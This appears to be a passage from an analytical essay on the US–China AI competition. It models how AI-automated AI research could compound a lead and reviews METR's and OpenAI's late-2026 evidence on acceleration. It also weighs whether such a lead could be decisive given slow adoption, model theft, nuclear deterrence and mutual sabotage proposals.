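| Follower's own yearly growth | Strength of copying, c | Lead in ratio | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6 months |
| 1.4 times | 1.0 | 2.8 | 9 months |
| 2.0 times | 0.5 | 4.0 | 12 months |
| 1.4 times | 0.5 | 8.0 | 18 months |

These numbers are illustrative. Chip controls slow the follower's own growth, and in the first two rows they extend the lead from six months to nine. Restrictions on distillation weaken copying and extend the lead to twelve months. In each case the lead settles at a new level rather than compounding. With no copying, the leader's advantage in the first row would double every year without limit.

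The lead could still keep growing if American companies stopped selling access to their best models, because Chinese developers would then be unable to distill the latest ones. For now, the American companies earn money from each query, including a distiller's, so their sales create a security externality much like Nvidia's. Unlike Nvidia, they have a commercial reason to prevent distillation, because the customer may be building a competing product.

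## AI that speeds up AI research

Amodei argued that a temporary American lead in AI could become lasting because AI would help to build better AI. People used to do nearly all the designing of training methods, writing of code and running of experiments. As models improve, they take over more of this work, so a company gets more research done each month and finishes its next model sooner. That model then takes over more of the research. If this loop is strong enough, it will produce the increasing returns that German conquest and Japanese memory chips failed to sustain. Late in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and an outside evaluator released unusually detailed evidence about whether the loop has begun.

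### How the feedback works

Economists usually write the loop as an equation for software quality, A, which is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. A training method that produces the same model with half the computing doubles A. If C is computing power, then

dA/dt = k·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β)

The product C·A stands for the research that AI systems can do, since more chips can run more copies of a model and better software makes each copy more useful. The exponent λ is the return to research effort. If it is 0.5, four times as many AI researchers only double the pace, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

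growth rate of A = k·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

With constant computing power, growth speeds up if r = λ/β exceeds 1, because each improvement then adds more to research capacity than it takes away by using up easy ideas. Here r is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. The equation has the same form as the earlier growth rule dx/dt = k·x^p, with p = 1 + λ − β.

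The size of r also determines what happens to a lead. Suppose that two developers start with equally good software, that one of them has four times the computing power, and that λ is 1:

| r | Time for each doubling of software quality | Leader's eventual advantage in software |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times the previous one | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 256 times |
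| 1.0 | The same | No limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | No limit |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | No limit |

When r is below 1, A^(β−λ) eventually grows in proportion to C^λ, whatever its starting value. A is then proportional to C^(λ/(β−λ)), or C^(r/(1−r)), so the software ratio settles at the compute ratio raised to r/(1−r). If r is 0.5, that exponent is 1, and a leader with four times the computing power ends up with software four times as good. It also has four times as many chips to run that software on, so its AI systems can do 16 times as much work.

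An early lead in software fades if r is below 1 and both sides have equal computing power. Suppose r is 0.5 and one developer starts with software twice as good. By the time the other's software has improved tenfold, the lead is down to 10 per cent. As r approaches 1, the eventual advantage from extra chips becomes enormous but takes longer to arrive. If r is 0.8, a leader with four times the chips has software 39 times as good by the time the follower's has improved 16-fold, still far short of the eventual 256 times.

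A government that believes r is well below 1 should therefore care about its rival's chips but hardly at all about who is a few months ahead. If r is above 1, it has to worry about both. The equation leaves out copying, which can keep a lead small, as distillation from American models has probably done.

### What six months is worth

If capability doubles at regular intervals, a lead in time converts into a lead in ratio as follows:

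lead in ratio = 2^(delay/doubling time)

| Capability doubles every | Two-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| 3.6 months | 1.47 | 3.2 |
| 1 month | 4 | 64 |

If the whole field sped up, a follower that stayed exactly six months behind the leader could fall from 71 per cent of the leader's capability to less than 2 per cent.

These ratios mean little unless we know what is doubling. The 3.6 months in the middle row is a recent estimate of the doubling time for the length of task that AI models can complete. If the leader's models can handle tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, the models of a follower six months behind can handle tasks that take about 8.5 hours. That is a large difference, but it does not make the leader's economy or armed forces 3.2 times as strong. Nobody has yet measured any broad capability doubling every month.

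### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from the history of software by comparing how fast research effort grew with how fast programs became more efficient. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, used a central value of 1.2 for AI research itself, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into less than one.

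That range includes both a loop that soon fades and one that accelerates sharply, so the central value of 1.2 should not carry much weight. The historical record is also a poor test, because AI companies increased their staff and computing power together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed, and because people did all the research. Since r probably falls as software approaches whatever limits exist, it may not stay above 1 for long even if it starts there.

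Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. Better models provide more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the first stage is much stronger than he expected, because a moderate improvement in models recently added a great deal of labour. He changes his view of the second stage only slightly, since experiments may still run short of computing power. The third looks a little stronger to him, because some recent progress came from new methods that made improvement easier. Overall, Davidson finds an accelerating loop moderately more likely than before, and is more confident that full automation will come sooner. Early automation does not by itself imply that growth will accelerate afterwards.

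### Computing power as a bottleneck

An AI researcher that thinks ten times faster still has to wait for a training run to finish. The equation includes computing power only as a way to run AI researchers, but their experiments need it too. Suppose labour has a share α in research and experiments have the rest. Total effort is then (C·A)^α·C^(1−α), which simplifies to C·A^α, and growth accelerates only if α·r exceeds 1. With r at 1.5, the loop would accelerate if labour were the only input, but if α is 0.5, α·r is 0.75 and the loop slows down.

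Even this version lets extra labour partly make up for scarce experiments. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, additional researchers are useless once the chips are busy. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, and when it is near 0, no amount can. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got 2.58 when they counted all research computing alike, but roughly zero when they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

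Evidence from the same four companies can therefore support either side. The disagreement is largely about whether a method that works in a small experiment will also work in a model a thousand times larger. If it usually does, AI researchers can test many ideas on the chips they already have.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that labour was a constraint until recently. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports one researcher's explanation that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement. With AI help, they try far more ideas. That would not have happened if every chip had already been in use for more valuable work.

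But the extra labour seems to bring rapidly diminishing returns. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much labour it would take to double the pace of progress. Overall capability is training compute multiplied by software quality, so their growth rates add. If software previously provided half of the growth, software progress has to become 3 times as fast to double the total, or 2.5 times as fast if it provided two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. If labour and experiments matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9. Cotra guesses a factor of about 10 after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

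Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This matches Cotra's guess, but the match is weak evidence because the staff were voting with emoji in informal Slack polls. If both numbers are roughly right, ten times the labour has produced only twice the progress.

Writing code is also only part of a researcher's job. Readers raised this problem with METR researcher Thomas Kwa's model of how much Anthropic's researchers had sped up. If half of a researcher's time goes to work that coding cannot replace, free and instant coding can at most double useful output. A team may write much more code and test many more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before.

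Davidson argues that a doubling of progress from extra labour shows that research does not need labour and computing power in fixed proportions. He considers a later shortage of chips more plausible, and the doubling does not rule that out. The argument is sound if AI did cause the doubling, but Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence about the cause.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent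 of two and a half full-time staff on the project, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It did not test the unreleased models itself.

The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted separate trends to the scores from before and after October 2025. It included unreleased models and dated each one by the day most Anthropic employees could start working with it. The later trend was 1.9 times as steep as the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

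That interval covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team estimated a factor of about two, partly because of evidence they could not publish, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

A single large improvement could be mistaken for a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone fit a one-time jump with the arrival of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, followed by progress at the old pace. This explanation is difficult to defend once unreleased models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well.

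A jump widens the gap between a leader and a rival once, whereas a steeper slope means that each month of delay puts the rival more points behind. METR's later trend rises by about 29 points a year, which implies a rate of about 15 points a year before October 2025. A follower seven months behind would have trailed by 9 points on the old trend and would trail by 17 on the new one.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase in pace by October 2026. On that guess, if the pace doubled, everything other than AI would have raised it by about a fifth. Anthropic's staff had no shared view of the cause, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

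A doubled pace doesn't show that r is above 1. If computing power and research staff both grow at a rate g, then in the equation software improves at r·g without AI researchers and at r·g/(1−r) with complete automation. If r is 0.5, the pace of software progress doubles with complete automation, then stays constant for as long as computing power keeps growing at g.

On this reasoning, Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 for software would require an r of 0.60 to 0.67. Anthropic has not fully automated its research, so an increase of that size would suggest a higher r, but only if it were permanent, because any sudden addition of research labour speeds up progress until the easier ideas run out. METR has about a year of data since October 2025, which is too little to tell whether the increase is permanent.

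### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR saw this material, and wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

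An outsider would need this material to estimate r. Estimates of algorithmic progress show how fast A is growing, and details of bottlenecks show how much additional research effort achieves. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This finding is important for anyone worried about compounding, but it is also one of the hardest to check.

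Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. If so, the details could give a rival cumulative gains, and the company was protecting the method behind its lead. The explanation would also suit a company that wanted competitors to know less about its business for ordinary commercial reasons. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies.

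Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress, but this adds less evidence than it might seem to. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same document, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

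METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models as of July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, but it makes the statement partly a forecast. Anthropic was also selling shares to the public that autumn, and rapid progress would appeal to investors as well as being a risk it had to disclose. METR's estimate is better evidence of the present pace, even with the redactions.

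### Time horizons and tasks without clear answers

METR's second study of November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested public models on tasks rated by how long they take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. On a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, and METR estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

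Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier plot. On this measure, progress was already fast and has become only about a tenth faster. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks, but it doesn't show the field as a whole progressing twice as fast as before.

The study also included work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

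Much of this pattern probably comes from how developers train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but finding out whether a research direction was wise may take a year. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and those three mostly cover programming and mathematics. The fourth, a test of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed none, although Epoch had only about a year of earlier data to compare with.

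Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals. Suppose that choosing goals and interpreting results take a fifth of the time in a research project. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project could go only five times faster. The loop of AI speeding up AI research would then stop accelerating unless models learned to do those tasks too.

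In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) emphasise a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also argue that the slow pace at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will. That argument applies only partly to the loop of AI speeding up AI research, because the loop runs inside a few companies that are eager to reorganise around AI. Their point about open-ended tasks applies directly to those companies.

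Data on real work support some of this caution. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, using tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. If the internal horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would put them only 18 months behind. Naam's more serious objection is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from the benchmarks predicted.

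### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

OpenAI has released evidence of a different kind. Before a model learns to answer questions or use tools, its developer trains it to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it has not seen. If p is the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next,

loss = average of −log p

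so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published this figure for OpenAI's models, measured on the company's own code. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic made the opposite choice about much of METR's evidence.

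overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability for the correct next piece of text rose from 37 to 47 per cent between the first and last of these. OpenAI expects further new abilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70.

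METR fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Standard scaling laws predict that loss will fall more slowly over time, because each further reduction usually takes a larger increase in computing power than the last.

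OpenAI may instead have been catching up after a slow period. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model from around March 2026 then applied two years of ordinary research at once, and larger training runs followed. The loss figures fit this account. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as METR's trend line gives for 2022 to early 2026. OpenAI's models therefore made little further progress on this measure for almost three years after GPT-4, perhaps partly because some were smaller and cheaper to run. Faster progress after a near-standstill is weak evidence that AI has sped up research, though AI may well have helped with the recovery.

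Other measures of capability have not shown a similar break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in a research note of 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Loss doesn't capture this ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

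In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and also stressed that loss doesn't measure this later stage. A company can improve its models greatly without reducing their loss, and a sevenfold change in how fast the loss falls doesn't mean capability is growing seven times as fast. Pachocki expects that AI might bring a burst of new pretraining methods as soon as 2027. If that happens, loss could become a more direct measure of the feedback.

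### Faster progress and a growing lead

METR's study of Anthropic follows one company over time, as do OpenAI's loss figures. Such data can show that a company has sped up, but not that it is advancing faster than others.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests that Anthropic accelerated because it was catching up. The pace at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The pace of Anthropic's models didn't double until late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up with OpenAI and took the lead. If each company doubled its pace only once, the frontier did not speed up twice, and Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

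This account doesn't require AI to have sped up AI research, since in 2024 nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration. METR's figures give it some support, because the estimated acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers. METR says the gap could also exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also saw redacted evidence for AI's contribution, which nostalgebraist could not take into account. Anthropic's late adoption of a known method probably explains part of its acceleration, but without that evidence it is difficult to say how much.

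To show that a leader is pulling away, a researcher would have to find that its lead in time is growing. For the United States and China, the average delay would have to rise above the seven months that Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026.

The feedback also helps followers to some extent. When a company sells access to a model that can write research code and run experiments, other developers can use it too. They can also use open models that are nearly as good. A leader's advantage in research therefore comes mainly from the gap between the models its own staff use and the best ones available to everyone else. A company that releases its models quickly gives up much of that advantage.

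Comparisons of released models don't measure this private advantage. The scores in METR's study show that Anthropic had unreleased models better than its public ones, but Chinese companies have not published comparable dates for their internal models. The true lag between the two countries could therefore have grown during 2026 without changing the published comparisons.

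## Whether a lead in AI would be decisive, and what rivals can agree

A country has a decisive advantage when its lead is large enough for it to impose terms on all its rivals, even if they resist. A country that pulls ahead in AI would still have to turn its better models into that much power. Many arguments for withholding chips from China assume that such an advantage is within reach. If governments believe this, their belief affects what they can agree on, even if it is false.

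### From an intelligence explosion to world domination

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether this would give the leading project a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as enough superiority, in technology and other things, to achieve complete world domination. That depends largely on how long the explosion lasts compared with the gap between projects. If the explosion takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably advance together, and if it takes months or years, either could happen.

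Bostrom looked at earlier technology races to see how large the leader's advantage tends to be. The Soviet Union trailed the United States by four years in testing an atomic bomb and by nine months in testing a thermonuclear device. In 1961 the two countries sent people into space within a month of each other.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *Situational Awareness* (2024), arguing that a lead of months could be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. He compared such a lead to the one in the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with much better technology destroyed Iraq's army with few losses of its own. But the coalition's lead was in weapons its forces had already bought and trained with, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

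Amodei argued in 2025 that a temporary American lead in AI could become durable, and warned in a 2026 essay that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies that Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics would stop mattering.

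A lead in AI is decisive only if it lasts or grows and the leader converts it into military or economic power in time. Rivals must also fail to match it by their own work, by theft or by joining forces, and be unable to deter the leader from using it.

From 1945 to 1949 the United States alone had a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb, but this was not enough for it to dominate the world easily. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in mid-1948, when the United States had about 50 bombs. In 1949 an American military committee concluded that the planned atomic attack on Soviet cities would not by itself make Moscow surrender. The monopoly ended that August, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb its scientists had copied from an American design, partly with the help of the spy Klaus Fuchs. The case doesn't prove that the United States could not have dominated the world, because its leaders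 chose not to fight a preventive war.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country that leads in AI might gain a decisive advantage without fighting anyone. Davidson asked in 2025 whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. If AI and robots can do nearly all work, a larger economy can build more of both, so its growth rate may rise as it gets larger. A country with an early lead could then end up producing nearly all of the world's output.

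How far it gets depends on how fast others follow. Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of world output, and everyone else repeats its growth two years later. Before AI, all economies grow by 3 per cent a year. The leader's share then settles as follows:

| Leader's new growth rate | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|
| 3 per cent a year | 25% |
| 30 per cent a year | 35% |
| Doubling every year | 56% |
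| Doubling every three months | 99% |

These figures are illustrative. Even at the very fast rate of 30 per cent growth a year, a leader with followers only two years behind would produce barely a third of the world's goods. If the others never followed and kept growing at 3 per cent a year, the leader would produce more than all of them together in about five years.

In the last row, factories, mines and power stations would have to double four times a year, which is much harder than doubling the quality of software. The acceleration in AI research since late 2025 is therefore weak evidence for such growth. A leader might also sell its new goods and machines abroad, which would speed up the followers.

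### Slow adoption by armies and firms

New technology often takes decades to change an economy. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. They took another twenty years to reach half. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to get the full benefit. Armies have similar difficulties with training, procurement and doctrine.

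People often take slow adoption as proof that a short lead in AI can't matter, but this doesn't follow. Both sides adopt slowly, so what counts is the difference in their conversion times:

leader's window = lead in time + follower's conversion time − leader's conversion time

If the leader is seven months ahead and both rivals take three years to convert an AI advance into a new capability, the leader still has seven months alone with that capability, but they begin three years later. If the leader takes three years and the follower two, the follower fields the capability five months before the leader.

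Countries have lost early leads in military technology before. Britain commissioned the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 Japan and the United States had stronger carrier forces. The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the carrier to show that success with a new weapon depends on a military's money and its ability to reorganise. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding similarly argues that countries rise economically by spreading general-purpose technologies widely rather than by inventing them first.

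China may be competing more on adoption than on building the best model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress because of Beijing's priorities and the constraints on their industry. The United States could then have a seven-month lead in models while China leads in using them in factories.

Cyber operations are the main exception to the slow conversion of an AI lead into power, since a government can use a better model against a network without building anything. Drone software can also change within weeks during a war, as it has in Ukraine. Very capable AI might speed up its own adoption by redesigning factories and training staff, though it can't make concrete set or a legislature approve a budget any faster.

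### What a stolen model is worth

Van Evera's transfer discount, the share of a resource's power lost when a conqueror takes it, seems at first close to zero for AI. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the same model, and a trillion one-byte weights fit on an ordinary disk. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), described 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security. Companies could not yet reach the highest level, which is meant to stop the most capable states.

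But a model can't run without chips and power. Suppose the owner has enough chips to get 100 units of useful work a year from its model, and the thief has a fifth as many. The thief gets 20 units from the stolen model, so the transfer discount is 80 per cent. If the thief was already using those chips to run its own model, and that model was 60 per cent as useful per chip as the stolen one, it was getting 12 units before the theft, so the theft adds only 8.

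The gain from stealing a model also shrinks quickly. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, the owner's next model will soon handle tasks twice as long as the stolen one can. The thief can keep up only by stealing repeatedly or by learning how the owner made the model. Stealing training methods therefore brings a more cumulative gain, because even a thief with few chips can apply them to its next model.

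Having fewer chips reduces the value of a stolen model much less when the work needs only a few copies of it. One copy might find a flaw in a widely used program or help to design a weapon, and a country with a fifth of the leader's chips could use the result just as well. Theft therefore does more to deny the leader a monopoly on particular dangerous capabilities than to close the gap in total economic output.

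### Other countries' leverage

Countries that fear a leader can also work together, and Van Evera argued that aggressors now face coalitions sooner, partly because communication is faster. But pooling computing power would achieve little at present, because all countries other than the United States and China together had only about 10 per cent of the capacity in Epoch AI's 2025 list of large clusters.

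America's allies have far more power to withhold supplies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's best processors, largely in Taiwan. An American government that openly sought dominance over everyone would be asking these suppliers to help it. They would probably keep helping while they feared China more, but their cooperation gives the allies a say in how the United States uses its lead. China has no such control over the leading chipmakers, although it dominates the refining of rare earths and has used export limits as leverage.

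### Survivable nuclear forces

A state that can answer an attack with nuclear weapons is hard to coerce, however advanced its rival's software is. Suppose the state has 600 deliverable warheads, roughly the size of China's whole stockpile in 2025. If the rival has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, by destroying it on the ground or intercepting it, about six will still arrive. At 99.9 per cent, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one will arrive.

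Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examine how AI might change nuclear deterrence in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025). To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers, disable the command system or intercept missiles in flight. Each task faces physical limits that better software only partly removes. The defender can also disperse its launchers or build more missiles, possibly using AI of its own.

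The calculation assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently, but a single flaw in a command system could disable hundreds at once. Exploiting such a flaw is the most plausible way for AI to break nuclear deterrence. The attacker would have to risk its own cities on a method it could never fully test. Few governments would do that, but the other side might still worry enough to put its forces on higher alert.

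Nuclear weapons also don't protect a country from a rival's economic dominance. No government could credibly threaten nuclear war over a rival's economy growing too large or its companies taking over foreign markets. The country leading in AI could therefore become dominant gradually, without ever giving others a good occasion to make that threat.

These obstacles are linked, because faster AI development would make each of them easier to overcome. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that development becomes extremely fast, which would give the leader a 70 per cent chance of overcoming each of three obstacles: slow conversion, rivals catching up, and deterrence. Otherwise, its chance with each is 20 per cent. The overall probability of a decisive advantage is then about 4 per cent, whereas multiplying the three average probabilities of 25 per cent gives 1.6 per cent. Sceptics who examine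 each obstacle separately can therefore underestimate the danger. Still, at the speeds measured so far, a lead of several months seems very unlikely to let the United States or China impose terms on the other.

### Deterring a bid for dominance

States might also stop a rival before it reaches a decisive advantage, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of the AI company Scale AI. They expect that if any state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, through anything from covert interference to open attack. This threat should deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the major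 powers.

They recommend making the arrangement more stable, for instance by stating clearly what would provoke a response, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens in large projects. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and strengthening a country's own economy and chip supply.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND replied in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the analogy between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is misleading. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike a rival that has attacked nobody, because of what that rival might be able to do later. This is the reasoning of preventive war, and the target may see the strike as the start of one.

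In Powell's model, war becomes certain when a shift in power exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stake that fighting would destroy. If a nuclear war would destroy half of the stake, the threshold is 100 percentage points, and no shift is large enough. If sabotage would destroy only 5 per cent and settled the matter in the same way, the threshold would be about 5 points. The comparison is rough, because sabotage seldom settles anything permanently. But it suggests that states are more willing to act on small shifts in power when they have a less destructive means of attack, and they can't be sure that the damage will stay small.

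Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough or agree on where the red line is. Jason Ross Arnold focuses on the first problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count data centres and chips, but a better training method leaves little for them to see.

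False alarms would be common if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose that in any month there is a 1 per cent chance that a rival is close to a breakthrough, and that intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of these cases but raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other months. Only about 15 per cent of their alarms would then be genuine.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered some of these objections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence has often worked without precise red lines. That is fair, since states don't need a perfect view of a rival to be cautious about provoking it. But the Cold War powers were trying to deter attacks that both sides would recognise immediately, and a training run that looks like every other one is much harder to deter. MAIM's claim that rivals would consider sabotage is probably right, but its case for expecting stability is less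 convincing.

### What belief in a decisive lead does

A government's choice to race or to restrain itself depends on what it thinks a lead would bring. The tariff game discussed earlier can show how, with racing in place of taxing imports. The payoffs for neutral states are again 3 for racing alone, 2 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing, and once one state races, the other does so for ever afterwards. Now let q be the chance, as the governments see it, that a state which breaks away wins a decisive advantage and gets 3 in every later round. Restraint pays if

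2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ[3q + (1 − q)]

which means that the discount factor δ has to be at least 1/(2(1 − q)). If racing also endangers the racer, for instance because it might lose control of its own systems, restraint becomes easier. The right-hand column subtracts 0.5 for each round in which a state races, and assumes that a state which wins can stop:

| Believed chance that breaking away is decisive | Discount factor needed | With danger to the racer |
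|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 50% | Restraint fails | 0.67 |
| 60% | Restraint fails | Restraint fails |

In the table's first case, once governments put the chance of a decisive win at 50 per cent, they will not keep to mutual restraint however patient they are, because the later rounds in which a cheater would be punished may never come. A moderate danger to the racer raises that limit to 60 per cent. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The table supports their argument only if the shared danger is large or a decisive win looks unlikely.

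The calculation applies whether or not q is correct. A government that doubts a lead would be decisive can still race if it thinks the other government believes it would be. American statements that the United States must win the race may therefore make Chinese restraint less likely, whatever American officials privately believe.

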